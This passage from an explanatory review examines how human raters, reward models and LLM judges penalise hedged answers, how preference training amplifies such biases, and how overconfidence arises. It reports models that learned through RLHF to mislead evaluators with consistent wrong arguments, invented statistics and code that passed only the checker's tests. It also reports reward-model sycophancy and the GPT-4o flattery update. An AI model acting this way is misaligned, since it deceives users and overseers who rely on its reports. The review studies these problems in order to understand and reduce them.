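Cavalier and colleagues collected their data in late 2023 and thought the AI label might lower ratings less as patients got used to AI. Studies from 2025 show little sign of this. In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults advice on eating eggs with high cholesterol, on chest pain and on freezing eggs for later pregnancy, attributing it to a nurse, a specially trained "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On the first two topics, people rated the advice 3.53 out of 5 for credibility when it came from the nurse, 3.13 from the AI nurse and 3.21 from ChatGPT, so the medical-sounding title did not raise the AI's rating. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, the gaps between the nurse and the two AI sources are equivalent to a d of 0.3 to 0.4, about the same as in the 2024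 study by Reis and colleagues or slightly larger.

In the same study, people with more experience of AI tools rated every source as more competent, including the human nurse. The gap between the nurse and the AI nurse was slightly narrower among experienced users, but that could be due to chance. People who were more sceptical of doctors rated the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), so the AI label doesn't lower ratings for everyone, and its effect may be weakest among the people least likely to see a doctor.

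Landrum and colleagues found that participants also rated surprising advice as less credible. Half read advice that matched common expectations, such as going to the emergency room for chest discomfort. The rest read accurate advice that contradicted them, such as managing acid reflux when the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The unexpected advice scored 0.34 points lower for credibility overall and 0.48 lower in the chest-pain case. An accurate answer can therefore lose about as much credibility by contradicting common sense as by carrying an AI label. Advice to rest a cold similarly lost out to antibiotics in Bangalore.

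The closest thing to a direct repeat is a class project, Zhao's (2025) *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. It reran one of the empathy experiments with 272 participants and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The human label raised perceived empathy by a d of 0.47, compared with 0.34 in the original. With so few participants, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7, so the result is evidence that the effect persists but not that it has grown. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of research on emotional support, also reports that people rate AI's language as more empathetic, mark it down when they believe AI wrote it, and still prefer human empathy.

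The discount had therefore not clearly shrunk by 2025. There is little evidence of a trend in either direction, because the studies used different texts, questions and populations, and nobody has repeated the same test on comparable samples each year. Many more people now use chatbots for health questions than in 2023, so repeating the Duke survey today could give a different result.

### Why training data rarely reflect the discount

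What follows for preference training is an inference, because none of these studies trained a model. Raters usually compare two answers that both come from models, and neither answer carries a label. A rater who knows this and trusts AI less will mark both answers down. The discount then disappears from the comparison, as the Bradley-Terry formula shows. If the answers deserve scores of s₁ and s₂, and each loses the same amount δ because AI wrote it, the chance that the first wins is

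P = σ((s₁ − δ) − (s₂ − δ)) = σ(s₁ − s₂).

The δ cancels, however large it is. Someone who distrusts chatbots may still pick A when choosing between the two ibuprofen answers, and that vote is recorded the same way as one from someone who trusts chatbots completely.

On this reasoning, the votes reflect what makes one chatbot answer more attractive than another, but not people's reluctance to rely on a chatbot at all. Users are still reluctant when they read the trained model's answers, since they know the answers come from a chatbot. That reluctance may protect some of them from following bad advice, but it doesn't train the model to be more careful.

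The discount cancels exactly only if it lowers both answers' ratings by the same amount. Rubin and colleagues' findings suggest that it lowers ratings of AI's expressions of shared feeling more than ratings of other replies, so raters who know they are reading AI may reward warmth less than they would from a person. The discount could also enter the data when developers mix human-written and model-written answers, because raters sometimes recognise the source even without labels, as the physicians in the Hannover study did almost every time. A reward model trained on raters' choices could then learn to favour whatever made an answer look human, whether or not it improved the advice.

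## What preference data and reward models record

Suppose 100 raters compare the two ibuprofen answers, and 57 choose A while 43 choose B. The Bradley-Terry formula, which LMArena uses to rank chatbots, also links these votes to the reward model's scores. With r₁ as the reward for A and r₂ as the reward for B,

P(A beats B) = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ as before.

Solving for the gap gives

r₁ − r₂ = ln(P/(1 − P)) = ln(0.57/0.43) ≈ 0.28.

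A split of 75 to 25 would give a gap of 1.10, and a split of 99 to 1 a gap of 4.60.

Training finds the score gap between two answers by reducing a penalty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual penalty for each vote as −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the winning answer already scores much higher and large when it scores lower. With 57 votes for answer A and 43 for answer B, the average penalty is 0.693 if the two score the same, 0.683 if A leads by 0.28, and 0.743 if A leads by 1. Training therefore settles near 0.28, so a narrow majority produces only a small gap. This lowers the penalty by only 0.010 compared with scoring the answers equally, so votes on one question hardly affect a reward model. A slight preference matters when the same feature sways votes on thousands of questions, because a single adjustment then improves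 all those predictions.

The 57 votes don't record how strongly anyone felt. The stored data would look the same whether 57 raters firmly wanted reassurance and 43 firmly wanted caution, or all 100 were nearly indifferent and chose almost at random. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a forced choice hides a rater's uncertainty, and suggest adding an "unsure" option. They also argue that when an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, raters judge it by whichever stands out. Answer B's warning about the kidneys stands out mainly to someone who already knows that the interaction is dangerous.

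More votes would not solve this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers how working conditions could affect judgment. Suppose rested raters choose A 45% of the time, tired raters choose it 69% of the time, and each group casts half the votes. The average is 57%, so the reward model again puts A ahead by 0.28, although most rested raters prefer B. Ten times as many votes collected in the same conditions would measure the 57% more precisely without moving it towards 45%. The paper proposes this effect of tiredness and strain as a hypothesis and does not measure it. But the same arithmetic applies to any lasting influence on raters, including not knowing that ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril.

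### Uncertainty in seven preference datasets

Movva and colleagues looked for the features that separate winning answers from losing ones in seven widely used datasets, without deciding in advance what to look for. For each pair of answers, they converted both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network then represented each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model read example pairs and described each feature in words, and another model checked the descriptions on new pairs. A regression estimated how much each feature shifted the votes, holding the difference in word count constant.

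To check the method, they used one dataset in which some raters had explained their choices. In 60.4% of 5,000 comparisons, the explanation matched at least one of the features the method had found in that pair, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from those it hadn't found there. The table gives the results about certainty and doubt.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
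|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
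| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 (could be chance) | 12% |

HH-RLHF is an Anthropic dataset named for helpfulness and harmlessness. A change of −14 points means that the uncertain or deflecting answer would win an otherwise even contest about 43% of the time. The invented ibuprofen vote had the same split, so a reward model trained on such pairs would score the uncertain answer about 0.28 lower.

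The HH-RLHF result is weaker evidence that raters dislike hedging than it looks, because the feature covers two kinds of answer. "I'm not sure, but it may harm your kidneys" expresses uncertainty, while "That's a question for your doctor" avoids the question. Raters may be right to mark down the second, and the −14 doesn't show how much of the penalty applies to the first. The Community Alignment feature is closer to answer B's "it depends", and raters didn't seem to mind it. But many of those conversations are about taste, such as whether to take a luxury or a budget holiday, where people expect the answer to depend on the person.

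PRISM's results were the opposite of Reddit's. Its organisers encouraged raters to discuss contested subjects such as abortion and religion, and on those subjects raters marked down both answers that took a firm side and answers that refused to engage. People seem to want a definite answer when they ask for advice and a balanced one when they ask about politics. Movva and colleagues warn that developers often mix such datasets, and the conflicting votes could cancel out or affect the trained model in unexpected ways.

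None of these datasets consists of medical, legal or financial questions. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, because correctness might decide those votes. The figures therefore describe conversations in which accuracy mattered less. On a question about drug interactions, the penalty for expressing uncertainty could be smaller, because some raters would know the answer and vote on that basis. It could also be larger among raters who don't know the answer and have little besides tone to judge by.

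The features are also only correlated with the votes. An uncertain answer may lose because it is less useful in some other way. This matters less for training, because a reward model learns from correlations whether or not they are causal. Refusals are the clearest example. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered the predicted win rate by 31 points, often when the rival answer was unsafe. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena votes, and it scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. When they reversed the votes in 1,000 of the pairs with the strongest refusals and trained again, the score rose to 46.2% without hurting performance on other tests.

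A dataset can also record preferences only about things that differ between the answers shown. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from one model told to express diverse values and differed mainly in content. A developer who wants to know what raters think of precise caveats therefore has to show them answers with and without such caveats.

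### Small differences in votes, large differences in scores

*Relying on the Unreliable* reports a simpler count of hedges and expressions of certainty in the datasets behind an early open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which included HH-RLHF and two sets of comparisons from OpenAI. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, so about 47% of the texts with hedges had been chosen. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95%, compared with 2.72% of the chosen ones), so about 48% of the texts containing them had been chosen.

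In head-to-head comparisons, raters chose plain text about 9% more often than hedged text, and about 9% more often than text that explicitly expressed certainty. The paper concludes that raters have a bias against uncertainty and none towards certainty. But its own reliance experiment found that people treat a plain statement as a confident one. On that reading, raters do favour certainty when it is expressed without words like "certainly".

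The votes used to train the reward model were close to even, but its scores strongly favored plain openings over hedged ones. The researchers gave it questions about the capitals of countries and had it score the openings of possible replies, such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, openings that expressed certainty 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If those scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a predicted win rate of 99.7% for the plain ones. The test exaggerates the difference because the replies contained nothing but the phrase, whereas in real comparisons the hedged answer may also be longer, clearer or more accurate.

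In 2024, Leng and colleagues tested how reward models respond to stated confidence. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models that marks one answer in each pair as better. They added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to each answer, with a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. They then asked the reward models to compare two copies of the same answer, one with a high number and one with a low number.

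The version with the high confidence score usually won. That is reasonable for the better answers, but the high-scoring version also won for the answers marked as worse. When the better answer had a low score and the worse one a high score, the models chose the worse answer much more often than before, though a worse answer in RewardBench is not always a false one. The bias was subtler without an instruction asking for a confidence score. The researchers note that training data rarely contain such scores, so the reward models must have carried over a preference for confidence from other kinds of text. A model trained by direct preference optimisation showed the same bias.

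Both sets of reward models are now old. The main follow-up, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), covers five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The researchers first specified that a good reward model should rank a correct direct answer highest, followed by a correct answer with a hedge, a wrong answer with a hedge, and a wrong direct answer. The hedge was always "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...", and the questions came from four tests.

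The table gives results from one of the four tests, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including professional medicine, law and accounting. The last column is the average across all four.

| Reward model | Correct hedged answer beats wrong direct one | Wrong hedged answer beats wrong direct one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer has a hedge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
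| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 46.0% | 37.6% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen, small | 30.9% | 2.9% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen, large | 55.6% | 6.1% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama | 56.8% | 28.3% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama (leader) | 46.3% | 2.4% | 27.1 |

A good reward model would score high in both percentage columns, but the leading model chose a wrong answer stated directly over a correct answer with a hedge more than half the time. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points when the correct answer had a hedge. Better reward models still had this problem. The first model in the table, from *Relying on the Unreliable*, had the smallest loss, but its accuracy was already low. It scored 26.4% on RewardBench 2, while the leader scored 89.4%.

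The penalty for hedging also varied little with whether the reward model could answer the question correctly. On MMLU questions that the leading model got right, it scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time. On questions it got wrong, the figure was 98.6%. If the penalty had depended on the model's knowledge, it should have been much weaker on the second group.

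The researchers also let each reward model choose between low, medium and high stated confidence for an answer, and measured how closely the choice tracked accuracy on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The leader scored 0.35 and the OpenAssistant model 0.001. This result was more encouraging because it showed that at least some newer reward models link stated confidence to correctness, though weakly.

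The test is less informative about careful professional advice because its answers are only a line long and its hedge is the vague, first-person kind that people also like least. A reward model might score "Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys in some people who take lisinopril" quite differently, since that sentence is a direct statement.

Fein and colleagues found that reward models also favour agreement with the user. They added a suggested answer to questions that the reward model could answer correctly without one. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models still gave the highest score to an answer that agreed with it between 24% and 63% of the time. A garbled legal reference, like the one the man with the speed bump sent to a chatbot for his father, is a wrong suggestion of this kind, and a reward model with this bias would tend to favour a reply that accepted it.

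### Length in the votes and in the scores

The best-known bias in preference data is toward longer answers. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues studied it early on in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Singhal and colleagues found that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones, which gives a reward model a basis for treating length as a sign of quality.

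Chosen and rejected answers can be almost the same length. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. The paper finds that length alone can't distinguish the two groups. Politeness doesn't distinguish them either, since polite phrases were almost equally common in both.

Reward models' treatment of length has changed more than their treatment of hedges. Fein and colleagues tested the effect of length with school mathematics problems, where extra words can't make a correct answer more correct. They compared a wrong solution with a correct one of similar length, about 170 to 185 words, then with the same correct solution padded to about 477 words. The OpenAssistant model was responding to length, since it chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise,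 which is no better than guessing, and 83.7% of the time when it was padded.

The four newer models did the opposite. They chose the correct solution 75% to 85% of the time when it was concise, but only 56% to 71% of the time when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. A chatbot trained with such a model would be rewarded for brevity, which would please readers who dislike filler. But if the score falls with length alone, a warning about kidney function would lower the score as much as an equally long passage on heat pads.

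*Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that two methods of removing the influence of length on reward models' scores also made the models less accurate overall at predicting votes. Failures more than doubled on the questions where raters favour the longer answer. Some of those preferences were presumably justified, as when patients preferred fuller answers that specialists also rated highly.

Replacing votes with a checklist doesn't remove the incentive to write more. The same paper reports that one such training method gave 90.2% of the weight to criteria that reward an answer for including something. Longer answers met more of these criteria, but length had no such link to criteria that reward leaving something out.

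An answer can also look complete because it is vague. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes vagueness among the biases of preference models, along with length, lists, jargon and flattery. It defines vagueness as broad statements that touch on many aspects of a question without saying anything specific. GPT-4o's reply to the bariatric patient who asked about an antibiotic fits this definition, with its general cautions about allergies and side effects. Both this bias and the penalty for hedging can count against answer B, which is short, names one specific risk and says that the answer depends on the reader's kidneys.

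### When a model is the rater

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare answers, because the models are faster and cheaper. The comparisons will be just as biased if the models share the human raters' biases, and more biased if the models' biases are stronger.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test of whether phrases such as "I'm not sure" affect how language models judge answers. In the first part, a judge model sees a question, a reference answer and a chatbot's answer, and marks the chatbot's answer correct or incorrect. In the second part, it sees one correct and one incorrect response to an instruction, without a reference, and picks the correct one. The researchers had GPT-4o add phrases from the list of common expressions in *Relying on the Unreliable*, and people checked that the results read naturally.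 The added phrases did not change whether an answer was right.

The table shows how often each judge was right. The first two columns cover 844 correct answers written by GPT-4, and the last two cover pairs.

| Judge | Correct answer, plain | Correct answer, hedged | Pair, both plain | Pair, only the correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
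| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

On the first task, judges had a reference answer to check against. Even so, Llama-3 8B, the smallest Llama judge, accepted 95.0% of the correct answers when they were plain and 47.8% when they had a hedge. Larger judges generally lost less, but GPT-4o still lost 19 points. Every judge lost accuracy on the second task, which had no reference answer.

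Hedges made Llama-3 8B look better at spotting errors. Its accuracy in judging GPT-4's wrong answers rose from 46.8% to 87.2% when those answers had a hedge. But the judge was only more inclined to call any hedged answer wrong, which also makes it less accurate on correct answers. A developer who tested it only on wrong answers would mistakenly conclude that it handled uncertainty well.

The penalty for hedging was large enough to reverse a comparison between two chatbots. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's plain answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, they won only 22.8% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, GPT-4o went from 0.35 ahead to 1.22 behind, a drop of 1.57. Among the people who voted in HH-RLHF, uncertainty or deflection lowered an answer's score by about 0.28. The comparison is rough because the questions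 and hedges differ, but it suggests that this judge penalized hedging several times more than those raters did.

Hedging barely affected human judges. Nine people, three for each version of the answers, marked 100 answers as correct or incorrect using reference answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones, a difference of about one judgment in 300. The researchers' conclusion that people judge by correctness and don't share the models' bias is too broad, because the participants had the right answer and only had to check whether the chatbot's answer matched it. Raters in preference training usually have no reference answer and choose the reply they like better. Under those conditions, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers gave cautious answers the lowest ratings.

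The experiment does show that a clear question and a reference answer were enough to make people ignore hedges, but not enough for several of the models. A developer might reasonably expect the same instructions to work for both. It could then replace careful human markers with a model, see good agreement on unhedged answers, and not notice that the model was rejecting correct answers because they were hedged.

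The bias also appears outside question answering. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored job interview answers. Hedged answers averaged 2.610 and confident ones 3.276, and every model tested scored hedged answers lower. Attempts to correct the bias reduced the gap on average, but a few models stayed as biased as before or became more so.

Judges have improved since EMBER. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight of them on a set of answers with known winners. Padding an answer with irrelevant text changed the weakest judge's behaviour at a rate of 0.547 and the strongest judges' at about 0.13. Swapping the order of two answers reversed 32.0% of the weakest judge's verdicts and 11.7% to 14.7% of the strongest judges'. Because these tests covered padding and order, they don't show that the penalty for hedging has shrunk as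 much. They do make it plausible that the best current judges penalise hedges less than Llama-3 8B did, and unlikely that the penalty has vanished.

Taking the majority verdict of several judges helps less than one might hope, because judges tend to be wrong about the same answers. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The paper's formula uses ρ to measure how strongly the errors go together, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. At ρ = 0.5, the majority would be right only 81.6% of the time, barely better than one judge alone. If all three judges are models that mark down "I'm not sure", their unanimous verdict would pass that bias on to the reward model.

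## Whether training on these preferences produces overconfident models

The reward models described so far favour assertive answers, some of them heavily. Whether a chatbot trained with them becomes overconfident also depends on how hard the training pushes towards high scores and how often confident mistakes lower an answer's score. Researchers can work out mathematically how these two factors interact, but they need experiments to find out whether real models behave that way.

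### How training amplifies a slight preference

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the clearest account of the first part. The paper is about agreement with a user's false belief, but its central result covers any trait an answer can have.

The last step of preference training balances a high reward against staying close to the starting model. If training strikes that balance perfectly, the chance that the model gives a particular answer changes as follows:

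new probability = old probability × exp(β × r) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, and β is the strength of the training, which rises as the penalty for moving away from the original model gets weaker. Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A trait becomes more common if answers that have it tend to get a larger weight, exp(β × r), than answers that lack it (a positive covariance between trait and weight). The reason for the link doesn't matter. If assertive answers happen to be more complete, and raters care only about completeness, assertiveness will still spread. A rise in assertiveness after training therefore doesn't by itself show that raters like assertiveness.

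Applying the formula to assertiveness goes beyond the paper but is simple. Suppose a model's answers differ only in whether they are confident or hedged, and the reward model scores the confident ones 0.28 higher, the gap that a 57-to-43 vote produces. The table shows the share of confident answers after training.

| Confident answers before training | Strength 1 | Strength 5 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
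| 10% | 13% | 31% | 65% |
| 50% | 57% | 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 92% | 97% | 99% |

In the middle row, at a strength of 1, the model is confident as often as raters voted for the confident answer. At a strength of 10, it hedges only 6% of the time, although 43% of the votes went to the hedged answer. The strengths are illustrative, because β means little without the scale of the rewards, and the table doesn't describe any particular chatbot. But it shows that a slight preference among raters is compatible with either a slight or an extreme habit in the model.

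The effect also depends on how often the model answered confidently before training. At strength 1, the model that starts at 50% moves most, by 7 points, while the other two move by only 2 or 3. At strength 10, the model that starts at 10% moves most, by 55 points, so strong training can turn an occasional habit into the usual one. A model that already answers confidently nine times in ten can't do so much more often. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has almost no effect on questions where the model virtually always answers the same way.

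When training is weak, the type of answer with the higher average reward becomes more common, but stronger training can favor the other type. Suppose every hedged answer scores 0.2, while nine in ten confident answers score 0 and the tenth scores 1. Hedged answers score higher on average, and starting from an even split, training at strength 1 lowers the share of confident answers slightly, to 49%. Training at strength 5 raises it to 85%, because strong training heavily favors the few confident answers that score 1. A developer who checked only average scores, or only a lightly trained model, would miss this increase.

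Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by adding "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average than the corrections.

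The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, which favours high-reward replies as preference training does, but without further training. Choosing from more replies made the model agree with the user's mistake more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and correct the user more often on the others. The model also agreed with users more often after full preference training than before it.

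Preference training therefore doesn't push every answer the same way, and on most of these questions it pushed answers towards the truth. Hedging may be different, because the leading reward model that Fein and colleagues tested marked down vague hedges whether or not the model could answer the question itself. If a reward model marks down vague hedges on nearly every question, stronger training would encourage them on only a few.

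The formula also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. Real reward models make errors that training can exploit, so actual models could drift more or less than the formula predicts.

### When a hedge earns the higher reward

The worked example left out mistakes. A confident answer that turns out to be wrong should lose votes, and this gives a model a reason to hedge. As a simple approximation, hedging earns the higher average reward when

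e × d × L > b,

where e is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the rater notices, L is the reward lost for a noticed error, and b is the bonus for confident wording.

If b is 0.28 and L is 2, an answer with a noticed error would win about 12% of otherwise even votes. The table shows how likely an error has to be before hedging becomes the better choice.

| Share of errors that raters notice | Hedging pays if the chance of error is above |
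|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 10% | never |

In the last row, the chance of error would have to exceed 140%, which is impossible, so a model would earn more by stating a pure guess as fact than by admitting that it was guessing. That row is plausible, because Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported factual errors in assertive answers at about a tenth of the rate that the researchers did.

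The calculation overstates the benefit of hedging in one way, because it assumes that a hedge removes the whole penalty. Raters probably still mark down a hedged answer that they know to be wrong. It may also understate the benefit, since raters could punish a dangerous medical error much more severely than it assumes. If L were 5, hedging would raise the expected rating when the chance of error was above 56%, even if raters noticed only one error in ten.

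A few strong preferences against confident answers can outweigh many mild preferences for them. Suppose confident answers win 57% of the votes in nine out of ten comparisons, but only 1% in the tenth, where they contain a glaring error. They still win 51% of the votes overall. But Shapira and colleagues show that the average reward depends on the average log-odds, which here is −0.21, in favour of the hedged answers. Errors that every rater can see may therefore do much to keep a model cautious.

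Someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril usually doesn't know the answer, and the same person often rates the response, as on LMArena or with a thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that models become more agreeable when the people who ask the questions also rate the answers, because these raters will vote for answers that repeat their own misconceptions. By the same reasoning, they would also notice fewer errors.

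### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best experiment on whether training exploits what raters miss, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models (7 billion parameters) on two tasks with answers they could check. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a computer program.

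For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question and the other on general votes from LMArena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study checked programs with a few simple tests.

They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge whether answers were correct, without telling them whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers ten, and both groups earned more for being right. The last two columns show how often they accepted a wrong answer to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

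| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, LMArena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the first reward model, the readers' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

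The trained models had become better at seeming right. On the reading task, the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which readers easily caught. The trained model argued consistently for its wrong answers and backed them with invented evidence, including statistics, that readers found more convincing. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The trained model's program was also harder to read, so the evaluator had to rely on their own tests.

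The fault lay in the reward, which reflected what people approve of or check. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the training method alone doesn't explain the result. Careless checking doesn't explain it either, because the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

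The LMArena result comes closest to showing an effect of raters' taste, because its reward model had learned only from which answers people preferred. But people prefer answers for many reasons, and the trained model's arguments had become more consistent and apparently better supported by evidence, as well as more authoritative. The experiment doesn't show how much of the change was assertiveness. It also couldn't show whether training removes hedges, because the task required the model to pick one answer and defend it, which left little room for "it depends".

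The experiment's conditions were also demanding. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take about 15 minutes to read, so in three minutes readers could only search for supporting text. Most of the clinicians on MedArena also seem to have skimmed. Current models are far more capable than the ones in the experiment and would get more of these questions right, but a reader who relied on the argument alone would still struggle to identify the wrong answers.

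### Confidence before and after training

Wen and colleagues' result does not measure calibration, because a model can argue more persuasively without claiming more confidence. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 did measure it, using the probabilities that the model assigned to the options in multiple-choice exam questions. These probabilities matched the model's accuracy closely before post-training, which includes preference training, and noticeably less closely afterwards. Leng and colleagues, whose reward models favoured high confidence scores even for worse answers, also found that models trained with RLHF tended to overstate their confidence in their own answers.

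These comparisons show that the later stages of training can damage calibration. They are weaker evidence that raters' preferences cause the damage, especially for GPT-4, because those stages also include learning from example answers. Both comparisons cover models from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since changed their methods.

Studies of overconfidence in models measure different kinds of confidence, and good calibration of one kind doesn't guarantee good calibration of another. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 50 trivia questions with an internal confidence of 70% and gets 35 right. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but if it words every answer as "The answer is X", readers will take each one as certain and be wrong 30% of the time. Raters see only the wording, so their preferences probably affect the wording more directly than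 the probabilities.

DeVilling goes further and argues that confident invention is a structural consequence of RLHF, because raters reward fluent, complete answers and penalise "I don't know". The paper is an essay, and its examples can't show what causes the invention. In one, a chatbot with no access to a clock gives the exact time in Tokyo. When the user objects, it admits that it can't know the time. Raters may have encouraged the invented answer. But a model trained only to continue text would also tend to answer a question about the time with a time, because that is what usually follows such a question in writing.

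### Overconfidence without raters

Besides human preferences, overconfidence could come from a common way of training on questions with checkable answers, in which the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model does better by guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argues that benchmarks that don't penalise wrong answers similarly encourage developers to build models that attempt every question.

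*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) directly compared the effects of different rewards on three small models trained to answer questions and state how confident they were. Most of the questions were mathematical, and the rest required the model to reason from source texts. One reward scheme gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model stated. Another added a penalty based on the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts. If c is the stated confidence, this scheme gave 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one.

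Unlike the first scheme, the second penalizes exaggerated confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time but always states 95% confidence scores (0.95 − 0.60)², or about 0.12, lower per question than one that states 60%.

Of the eight schemes the researchers placed on a scale from overconfident to underconfident, the one that rewarded only correctness produced the most overconfident models. The Brier-based scheme produced well-calibrated models that were almost as accurate as those trained for correctness alone. On one set of mathematics problems, a model trained for correctness alone correctly answered 95.4% of the easy questions and 32.3% of the hard ones, while the same model trained with the Brier-based reward correctly answered 95.3% and 31.2%. Results for the other models and subjects were similar, except for one model on one set of problems, where badly formatted answers distorted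 the scores.

No human rated these answers, so raters' taste can't have caused the overconfidence. Rewarding correctness doesn't directly push a model towards overconfidence either. Tan and colleagues show that a reward which ignores a model's stated confidence favours neither high nor low values, and they cite evidence that models are already overconfident before reinforcement learning. The simplest interpretation is that this reward gives a model no reason to correct its existing overconfidence, though training could also make it worse indirectly. Comparing schemes after training can't distinguish these possibilities.

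The two explanations predict slightly different behavior. Rewarding only correct answers encourages a model to answer when it should abstain, but doesn't affect whether the answer begins "I think" or "Certainly". Raters' preferences could encourage unhedged wording as well as guessing, since raters dislike refusals. Unhedged wording in open-ended advice, where no program can check the answer, would therefore be better evidence of raters' influence than wrong answers to factual questions.

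Commercial models have been trained both to answer correctly and to give answers people prefer. A developer can reward correctness on medical questions that have an answer key, such as those from a licensing exam. It has to rely more on what raters or their substitutes prefer when the message comes from someone with a sore back and a prescription for lisinopril. A chatbot that tells that person ibuprofen is safe might have learned to guess from the rewards for correctness and to sound certain from the training on preferences.

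### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update is unusual because it comes from a developer that could see every part of the training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several signals at once, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The company believes its changes, including a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

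On this account, raters had preferred confident answers all along, and the weights on the other signals determined how much that preference affected the answers users got. This fits the theory, because training responds to the difference in combined reward between confident and cautious answers. If raters add 0.28 to the score of confident answers and another signal subtracts 0.28 for unjustified confidence, training won't favour either unjustified confidence or caution.

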